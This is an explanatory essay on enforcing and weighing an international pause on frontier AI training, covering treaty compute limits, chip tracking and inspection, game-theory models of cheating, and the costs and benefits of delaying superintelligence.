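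Inspectors could therefore count new chips at a handful of factories. Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch looked only at the largest sites and used public sources. Governments could demand sales records, which would probably close much of the gap.

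### A ban on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that acts only when both agree. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, and the two leaders could impose sanctions on those that refused. Scher and colleagues want every country included because they estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years before someone else caught up.

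The treaty measures training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Size of a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Developers could spend at most 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model. These limits are so low that the treaty would prohibit anyone from training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 again, since it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. People could keep using existing models, and developers could get exemptions for products such as self-driving cars and medical systems.

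Any group of chips faster than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to pass 10²². Someone with an unmonitored group of chips could therefore easily evade the approval rule, but not the ban. To stop people from linking several small groups, the treaty counts chips with a fast enough connection as one group.

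Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by checking company records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors at the declared sites would check what the chips were doing. The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes the rules harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor compliance partly by interviewing them.

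A country that broke the rules would first face diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, other members could do more to disrupt its project. The ban has no end date, but Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it after researchers have built a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue what people intend. The executive council would decide when that condition was met.

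The council's voting rule would help today's governments bind later ones. If two governments must both agree to loosen the limits, and each independently refuses 90% of the time, the limits have about a 90% chance of surviving ten votes, compared with 35% for the single society in the earlier example. The rule would not stop a government from cheating instead of asking for a vote.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story about how the two governments should act. Semafor quotes the group's head, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying, "We're not exactly de-growthers." According to the group's *AI 2040*, superintelligence in the story would have arrived in 2030 without government action. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. They therefore accept much of the claim that superintelligence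 is inevitable and dispute only the timing.

*A short summary of AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China sign an agreement in 2029. Each country declares its compute, and the whole world temporarily stops new training runs. The two governments then move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres, and each country's auditors can inspect the other's centres.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would then resume training in the early 2030s, under a ceiling on capabilities that both governments would raise together. Around 2035 they would stop, once their AI systems matched top human experts. These systems would work on alignment inside guarded data centres for the next five years, and work toward superintelligence would begin in 2040. Plan A therefore combines several years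 of paced development with a pause. Other countries would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but little say in the rules.

#### Checking what the chips do

Auditors have to tell whether a chip is running an approved model or training a new one. One approach is to freeze a copy of the model and its code. Auditors can then reproduce any of its answers from about 2 megabytes of input per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). A large training run would need at least a million times the permitted data or computing, so it would be hard to disguise as ordinary use.

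*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that inspectors could add to existing chips and that could, in principle, be built from parts already on sale. Users' data would stay inside the building. But the system would work only if guards and inspectors made sure nobody rewired it.

Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years to develop. But Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is not on track. Alexander's estimate seems plausible for a prototype, but not for installing and defending the equipment across about 99% of the world's compute. Friedman also doubts that the plan could work without trust, because each side would still have to believe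 the other's initial declaration and trust the inspectors and their equipment.

#### If someone cheats

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. In one version of the story, a hidden project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with about 200 million worldwide. Alexander reports that the group calculated a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach rapid recursive self-improvement. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

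A government that openly broke the agreement could lose what it hoped to gain, because the newest computers would be in places where the other side could reach and destroy them.

The same worries explain why the pause lasts only five years. Alexander expects treaties to break down eventually, as New START did, while hidden projects keep advancing and better technology makes dangerous training cheaper. Plan S, a variant that aims for a much longer halt, would leave more time for alignment but also more time for these problems to develop. In a discussion under the announcement, a Plan A co-author said that Plan S might even be better.

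### The hardwired pause

An H100 chip can train models as well as run them, so the other two designs need auditors to watch the chips continuously. The hardwired pause would avoid this by building a fixed model into each chip's circuits. The chip's owner could run that model but could not use the chip to train another. A digital lock that accepted only approved models would be easier to add, but a government that had the chip could try to extract the key.

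The United States, China, and the countries whose companies make the chips and the equipment would all have to take part in such an exchange. Large-scale training would stop everywhere, but people could keep using approved models. Inspectors would have to watch the destruction of the old chips and the output of the factories.

The main advantage of destroying AI hardware is that restarting would take a long time. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down the existing chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they chose a milder treaty to preserve safe uses of AI and make agreement more likely. Destroying training chips would make an AI pause expensive to reverse, just as dismantling reactors did for Germany's nuclear exit, and could bind later governments more firmly than a promise or a vote.

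Replacing the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would also be expensive, at around $630 billion if each cost as much as an H100 did in 2025 (about $31,000). If an approved model turned out to have a dangerous fault, engineers could not retrain it and might have to replace the chips again. Even if everyone later agreed it was safe to resume, the factories would need years to produce enough training chips.

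Hidden chips would be a bigger threat here than in the other designs. If 1% of today's chips escaped destruction and ran at 40% of full speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months, assuming each was as fast as an H100. Countries that had complied would have given up the training chips they needed to restart their own programmes, so they would have to find the hidden chips or use force.

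### Inspectors inside laboratories

Governments could start by relying on people instead of new hardware to verify a pause. A commenter under *AI 2040* suggests stationing Chinese officials and researchers permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors. Scher and colleagues would also rely on inspectors until engineers had developed tamper-resistant controls for chips.

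An inspector who talks to researchers every day might notice a new training method that a device counting operations would miss. If 10,000 people worldwide could contribute to banned research, one inspector for every 20 would mean 500 inspectors, who would cost very little compared with the chips. Anthropic's embedded evaluators would already do some of this work, but a government inspector should not need the company's permission.

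But inspectors can watch only the laboratories they know about, and they learn the secrets they are supposed to guard. Another commenter asks what would happen if inspectors saw a far more efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would then know the method, and each could use it at a hidden site. The Soviet Union rejected resident atomic inspectors in the 1940s partly because they would see too much, and either government today could object for the same reason.

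### How small a hidden site can be

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips in monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as dangerous training needed less compute.

The estimate depends heavily on cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling towers or large chillers, although the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Most buildings that small have no such equipment, so the site is recognisable in satellite images. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a supermarket's or a hospital's. With 100, the installation fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample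 above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

Electricity records are less useful for finding smaller data centres. Worldwide, probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres use more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Concealment makes the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They note that the 10,000-H100 figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

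*Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), their summary of the work, concludes that a pause seems enforceable while a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100s. But a small site can also train a large model by running for longer. The four proposals in their survey that set a strict limit put it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. If hidden chips work at 40% of full speed, they reach those limits in the following times:

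| Training limit | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |

A site at the edge of what satellites can find would therefore take three days to exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP set by Scher and colleagues. Their treaty cannot depend on spotting buildings, so it needs an almost complete record of who has the chips. Exceeding the limit would not by itself produce a superintelligence, since companies have already trained models with more compute, so there is some room for error.

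Better algorithms reduce that room. Historically, the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁷ FLOP today, 10,000 hidden H100s would take eight years to train it. After three more years of progress at that rate, the same chips would take about three and a half months.

### Why a pause gives less warning over time

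Even without better algorithms, a pause can become easier to break. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months rather than six to catch up, because it has less left to learn from the leader as it gets closer. At first, 81% of its progress comes from learning from the leader.

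If both countries pause, the gap between their best AI models stays the same, but in Gan's model each country's compute keeps doubling every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. If the follower secretly resumes later in the pause, it starts from the same AI model with more chips, so its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two.

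The mathematics is simpler for a follower that learns nothing from the leader. If it is L months behind and secretly resumes d months into the pause, it catches up in

T = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) × e^(−γd)/κ]

months. Here κ is its research capacity relative to the leader's, and γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, ln 2/12. The factor e^(−γd) halves with every year of the pause. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months at the start, and in 2.4 months after a year. Evenly matched countries therefore have less time to respond.

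#### A numerical case

Gan combines the catch-up time with a game about monitoring. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other stays paused, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. A country that discovers the cheating in time would rather restart than stay paused, since racing gives it 1 instead of 0.6, and the cheater then gets 1 as well.

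Suppose inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that they miss it for w months, the time available to respond, is e^(−mw). A country has no reason to cheat if

2.5 ≥ 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw),

which simplifies to m ≥ 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m, while pausing together instead of racing gains it 1.5. The countries will therefore pay for a rate of at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. For a pause to last, w must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

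| Months into the pause | Time to respond, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At 24 months, inspectors could still deter cheating, but paying them would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1 it would get by racing. Voluntary cooperation stops being possible after 18.9 months. That limit would rise to 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but if it cost twice as much, no agreement could start. A two-month delay in restarting shortens the limit to 10.9 months, while a verified promise to match the leader's safety research extends it to 25.5 months.

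These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and deterrence is a weak standard. At the start of the pause, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable in the model, but a government that tried anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10% would cost each country about 5.2 in the model's units, more than three times its gain from cooperating. If one successful violation could produce an uncontrollable superintelligence, the 10% limit is the more relevant standard, and monitoring would have to become far cheaper.

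#### What this means for Plan A

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, over three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main case. That case assumes a 36-month pause at an earlier stage, when AI has only just automated the programming in AI research, so its result does not apply directly to Plan A. But Plan A raises both countries' capabilities at the same rate, which would leave them close to equal. Gan finds that cooperation between equals lasts 12.4 months if a rival needs the equivalent of a year's progress at full speed to gain a decisive lead. If six months' progress is enough, cooperation cannot start.

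In Gan's model, a secret project can use its country's growing stock of compute. Under Plan A, new chips go to audited data centres, so a secret project's compute should grow slowly, if at all. A government could still seize its own audited data centres and resume training openly. The other side would notice almost at once and have the whole catch-up period to respond, but that period would shrink as the data centres grew. The two governments could limit this by adding less compute during the pause, although much of the economic growth expected under Plan A depends on more compute.

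In Gan's model, greater fear can make a pause harder to enforce, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model it made a pause easier. Gan's main case assumes that racing carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. With risks close to those in the AI Futures Project's own scenario, the chance is 80%, and a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race. The rival would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it. That threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. The threat to destroy a cheat's computers could deter cheating when the threat to restart does not, because it does not require anyone to resume a race they consider suicidal.

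### Research, power and force

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, regulators would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about 7, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. But researchers can test many ideas with small experiments, and the treaty requires no approval for training below 10²² FLOP. Enforcing the research ban would therefore depend heavily on interviews and informers, which are less reliable than counting chips.

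Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress while making research public, so that no company can hide a dangerous discovery. Critics commenting on *AI 2040* object that publishing a more efficient method would make it available to everyone. One of the plan's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter limits if governments would support them. Openness seems better for a pause of a few years, when few people outside the agreement have enough chips to use a new method. Over several decades, openness would become much riskier as chips improved.

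All three designs would concentrate power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That risk is a good reason to prefer their treaty to a race, but it does not justify giving Washington and Beijing a veto while most countries have no vote. With the hardwired pause, whoever approved the models would decide which AI everyone else could use.

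The threat of force is the hardest part of any design to make credible. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once, so members must be ready to disrupt a project that sanctions do not stop. The United States and China could probably disrupt a project in a small country. But both have nuclear weapons, so neither could safely bomb the other's data centres without an understanding that this would not start a wider war. Plan A makes the computers easier to reach, but its threat of force still depends on that understanding.

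### What would make governments agree

The draft treaty relies mostly on trade limits and threats. Members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it, much as the ozone treaty cut off trade in CFCs, and would threaten sanctions or sabotage against anyone who continued development. These pressures work only after the United States and China have joined. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough to join in 2025, and they propose beginning with easier steps such as sharing information. They expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, so the plan does not strictly depend on a disaster.

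In Plan A's story, a series of alarming events convinces the US government that it has lost control of AI. China agrees to a pause partly because it shares these fears and partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Control over chip factories makes the rest of the world comply, and the threat to each side's computers discourages both from leaving the agreement.

The hardwired pause would need the strongest pressure. Trade limits could keep new training chips away from countries that refused, but they would not persuade the United States or China to destroy the chips they already had. Persuading them would probably take a disaster that both governments blamed on AI and expected to happen again.

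## Arguments for and against pausing AI

Even if a pause on AI could be enforced, it could do more harm than good. Germany succeeded in closing its nuclear reactors, but for years the closures probably caused more deaths than they prevented.

### Reasons to pause

#### Safety research needs time

Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably do what people intend. If researchers are making progress on this, each extra year before superintelligence arrives should lower the risk. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that only a long, stable moratorium may give researchers enough time.

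The main objection to a pause is that researchers can do little with the time it would give them unless they have capable models to study. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes racing but sets out the argument that if alignment progress depends on frontier progress, slowing the frontier also slows alignment research. This was also Amodei's reason for not wanting to slow down in 2023.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can test the finished system. Safety research would progress very fast for weeks or months and fast for about another year, then slow down as the easier problems ran out. He recommends developing AGI quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

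Grace replies in *AI pause the case for ASAP* that nobody can stop at exactly the right moment, because governments need time to act and developers can't tell how dangerous their newest models are. She also thinks that pausing once would make it easier to pause again, because many people assume pausing is impossible. One commenter doubts this, since the fight over pandemic measures may have made people less willing to accept them again.

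*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the choice between an early pause and a late one. It models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, two judgments Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start, with the compute for capabilities research moved to safety, cuts that chance to 15%.

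Starting the pause later is no better, even if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of what researchers learn from early models also becomes useless for later ones. In that case, the best time to start is month 9.2, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing immediately.

Pausing nine months too early is about three percentage points worse than pausing at the best time. Pausing too late can be worse than not pausing at all. In the main case, after month 16.7, an extra month of waiting adds risk because the model already in use is dangerous and little of the danger is still to come.

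Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so these figures are only illustrative. But they support Grace's view for today's models, which already write most of the leading companies' code. Amodei may be right about 2023, when models were far below Gan's starting point.

#### Some mistakes are permanent

People usually make a technology safe by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. This doesn't work when a failure leaves nobody able to fix anything. A government can lift a pause that has lasted too long, but people who lose control of a superintelligence may never regain it.

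Bostrom replies that waiting is also irreversible for anyone who dies in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might develop the medicine to save most of them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during an operation but will certainly die without one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, agrees that a well-made superintelligence could be wonderful, and says he once spent several years trying to hasten it. But he thinks the real choice is between rushing and taking the time to build it properly. In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the patient could wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom accepts this, and much of his paper is about how long to wait.

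#### The public has not consented

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he considers somewhat excessive. He suspects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

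A pause also affects people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. If a healthy majority voted to wait, some people who would rather have risked an early launch would die during the pause.

Häggström's argument is still the stronger one. Building a superintelligence exposes everyone to a new risk, whereas a disease threatens its victim whatever the AI companies do. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery, but a surgeon would ask for the patient's consent first. However, the need for consent justifies a pause only until people have had a real chance to decide, and no existing institution could ask them.

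#### Institutions need time

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists problems that very rapid progress could bring even if AI did what its makers wanted, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, a scramble for resources in space, and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't always solve alignment first and leave these other problems to an aligned superintelligence. A group that used AI to seize power, for example, would have no reason to ask the AI how to share that power.

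A better objection to a pause is that institutions mostly adapt to developments that have already happened. In the United States, most of the proposed laws came only after the Hugging Face break-in. If nothing new arrived during a pause, officials might feel less pressure to prepare. This argument supports pacing development more strongly than stopping it completely, although people could still learn plenty from existing models during a pause.

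### What a year's delay costs people now alive

Suppose a superintelligence is ready to launch and will end most deaths if it works but kill everyone if it doesn't. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people, or 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion, would die during a year's delay.

If the chance of catastrophe is 15%, the figure Roussel and colleagues use, launching now gives people an average survival chance of 85%. If a year of safety work cuts the risk to 13%, waiting gives them

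0.9925 × 0.87 = 0.863, or 86.3%.

The one-year pause is worth taking because it saves about 110 million lives on average. It would break even if the risk fell by only 0.64 percentage points. That is slightly less than 0.75 because some of the people who died during the pause would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

*AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that a pause can also be worthwhile when the starting risk is as low as 5%. In this calculation, a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk to below about 4.3% to be worthwhile.

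The result depends on several assumptions:

1. A successful superintelligence soon ends most deaths, for everyone.
2. A catastrophe kills everyone.
3. The risk falls because of the delay, and would not have fallen otherwise.
4. No rival launches first, and the delay lasts only a year.
5. Other threats to humanity are too small to matter over that year.
6. Only people now alive count, and they count equally.

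If superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, rather than all of them, a year's delay would lead to about half as many deaths. Medical progress during the pause would lower that number further, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would allow narrow AI systems for biology and medicine to continue. However, an uncontrolled superintelligence might leave some people alive, which would weaken the case for waiting.

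*Guys I might be an e/acc* describes a case in which a pause leads to more deaths than it prevents. The pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, which prevents 400 million expected deaths, but it also adds 600 million ordinary deaths. At today's death rate, that implies a delay of nearly ten years, so the risk falls by only about half a percentage point a year, less than the 0.68 points needed to break even.

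#### How long to wait

Bostrom's models use a higher death rate of 2.5% a year, based on an average of 40 more years of life. At that rate, cutting the risk of failure from 15% to 13% is not quite enough to justify a year's delay. If success would give people an average of 1,400 more years, launching now gives them an expected 1,190 more years and waiting gives them 1,189.

For a short delay, 0.75% is the better figure because much of the world's population is young. Over several decades, those people would age and their death rate would rise, so Bostrom's average would become more realistic.

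To find the best launch date, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year. Let m₀ be the death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. People should launch when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Starting from a 15% risk, with m₁ at 1/1,400, this gives the following waits:

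| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait at 0.75% deaths a year | Best wait at 2.5% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | 5.1 years | None |
| 13.3% (from 15% to 13% in the first year) | 8.4 years | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 4.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |

Waits are longest when progress is moderately fast. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work. The waits of five and eight years are probably too long, because the calculation leaves out the rise in death rates as people age.

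Short-termism can make people more willing to wait. Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year gives little weight to life centuries from now, and so has less reason to gamble on reaching it. With a death rate of 2.5%, this discounting raises the best wait in the third row from about three months to 17 months. Bostrom finds that the effect can reverse if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person then wants to get there sooner.

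The best date also depends on a person's age. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, and so benefits from waiting that year if the risk of catastrophe falls by at least 0.06 percentage points. For someone with a 5% chance of dying that year, the risk would have to fall by about 4.5 points.

### When future generations count

In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and argued that a short delay in technological progress would lose almost nothing compared with extinction, because civilisation could last for billions of years. If the future were a billion years long, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

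The 0.75% of people who die each year then hardly affect the calculation, which depends mainly on the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation during the delay. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and a superintelligence would remove it. With an initial AI risk of 15%, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers that risk by just 0.085 percentage points.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the same two dangers. It finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. A company's leaders might therefore want to launch AGI too early even if they understood the danger perfectly.

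Bostrom has not abandoned his older argument. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left the analysis of future generations for later work, which "might never get done". Replying to critics of the paper, he adds that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view. Häggström thinks these caveats let Bostrom avoid responsibility for a conclusion that policymakers may take literally. He also points out that many living people care about future generations, so a calculation based only on their own lifespans leaves out something they want.

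In *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, Matthew Barnett challenges the argument for delay. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, but AI systems that replaced people might build their own. Someone who cares only about total welfare might then see much less reason to delay. This depends on whether those systems would have lives worth living, which nobody knows. Most people would also object to being replaced, regardless of the effect on total welfare.

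### Risk per year and risk per step

Other dangers continue during a pause, and superintelligence might reduce some of them. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) examine when faster progress makes the world safer, and they distinguish two kinds of risk. Society faces a state risk for as long as it stays at a given level of technology (Goff, 2025). Nuclear war is an example, because it could break out in any year that rivals keep their arsenals. A transition risk comes from moving to the next level, for example by running a far more capable AI for the first time.

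Faster progress lowers total state risk because people spend less time in each dangerous state. It leaves transition risk unchanged if each step is equally dangerous at any speed, but raises it if haste makes people careless.

Suppose the world has to take four steps to reach safety, and faces a state risk of 0.5% a year until it gets there. At normal speed the steps take 20 years in total, and each adds a 2% risk of catastrophe.

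| Speed | Total risk if each step is equally dangerous at any speed | Total risk if a step's danger doubles when speed doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| Normal | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Double | 12.3% | 19.2% |

In the first case, going faster is always safer. In the second, normal speed is safer than either half or double.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar result in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. They argue that if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, there may be a limit to how fast it is safe to go, but complete stagnation never minimises risk as long as any state risk remains. They also argue that richer societies will give up more for safety, so growth makes risk low sooner. In the 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

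A commenter under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of conquest can drive governments to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. *Book Review* also objects that the case for speed is weaker for transition risks than for state risks. This matters for superintelligence because much of the danger may come from the first system that people can't control.

The 2024 paper also considers speeding up all technology together, whereas an AI pause would stop only one kind. Vaccines, reactors and defences against hacking could still improve. The pause would prolong other dangers only to the extent that reducing them depended on more advanced AI.

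Gan's model includes both kinds of risk and adds safety research. If that research achieves nothing, limiting capabilities work to 7.7% of a company's compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models stay in use for longer. If the research works about as well as the AI Futures Project expects, slowing down early does far more good than harm. The fact that other dangers continue during a pause is therefore a strong reason to use the time productively, but only a weak reason to oppose a pause that would be used that way.

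### How a pause could backfire

#### A sudden jump on restart

If chip production and research continue during a pause, developers will have more compute and better algorithms when it ends. This stored-up capacity, called an overhang, could make AI advance much faster afterwards than it would have without the pause. Limiting compute might not prevent an overhang. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Bostrom's worst case is a pause that lasts until people can build superintelligence on ordinary home computers.

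Developers don't have to use all that capacity at once. After a year's pause, a developer in Gan's model has four times as much compute, so it could follow its original schedule with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50% and use the rest for safety research or customers. An overhang can also lower the risk, because developers spend less time at each dangerous level. In his scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing. This result assumes that rushing doesn't make each step more dangerous.

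The worst overhang would therefore follow a pause that collapsed and left nobody able to limit the restart. Resuming development according to a plan that limits its speed would avoid most of the danger.

#### Less careful rivals

If careful developers stop, careless ones may reach superintelligence first. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states to shape the rules for AI.

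Suppose the leader in a race to superintelligence could reduce its system's risk of catastrophe from 15% to 13% by waiting a year, while its rival's system carries a 25% risk. If waiting gives the rival more than about an 11% chance of launching first, people now alive are better off if the leader does not wait.

Every side can cite the danger of a less careful rival as a reason not to pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that developers who fear catastrophe most, and think their rivals are less careful, have the strongest incentive to race. By racing, they raise the total risk they were worried about. Fear of a careless rival is therefore a good reason not to pause alone, but it also supports an agreement that stops all sides.

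#### A pause that never ends

A temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Even if they didn't procrastinate, they might usually be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and their successors could make the same choice.

Even a small chance that a pause keeps superintelligence from arriving in their lifetimes matters to people now alive. In one example, waiting a year raises their average survival chance from 85% to 86.3%, but a 1.6% chance of this outcome would cancel the gain. Future generations would lose little from a delay of a century, but could lose almost everything from a permanent ban if superintelligence is necessary for a very good future.

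A pause could also end investment in new chips and laboratories if investors expected a permanent ban. Bostrom lists recession among the possible consequences. AI companies pay for much of their safety research with investors' money, so governments might have to fund that research instead.

The greedy argument implies that people would restart too soon, rather than pause for too long. But Congress has renewed the US restriction on edited embryos every year since 2015, so an expiry date would not guarantee that a pause ended. Clear conditions for restarting would help more, as long as someone had the authority to decide and a reason to want the benefits.

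#### Too much power in a few hands

A pause would protect the leading companies because competitors could not overtake them. If it exempted national-security work, AI development could also move from companies to the military, with less openness and a greater risk of a coup. Bostrom worries that an international system for enforcing a pause could become a tool of totalitarian control.

Racing could also concentrate power. But monitoring has to become more intrusive the longer a pause lasts, which is one of the better reasons to prefer a short pause.

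### Which arguments apply to which kind of pause

| | Best argument in favour | Best argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | A leader can use its lead for safety work | Less careful rivals may overtake |
| Joint pause | Safety research gets time without giving rivals an advantage | It may collapse, last too long or concentrate power |
| Pacing | People can adapt and keep receiving benefits | Developers may still take a step that nobody can reverse |
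| Permanent ban | It avoids the danger if nobody can make superintelligence safe | It gives up the benefits forever |

Bostrom finds a unilateral pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But leads now last only a few months, so such a pause would be short. According to Fudan University, Anthropic said in June 2026 that one laboratory stopping alone would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause.

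A joint pause keeps rivals from gaining ground on each other for as long as everyone complies. If American and Chinese developers were equally advanced and about to build dangerous systems, Bostrom thinks both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. By the timing calculation, people now alive would gain from each extra year if it cut the risk by more than about 0.64 percentage points, as long as the pause didn't collapse or become permanent. The argument from consent also applies to a joint pause, because one company's pause doesn't give the public a say in what the others do.

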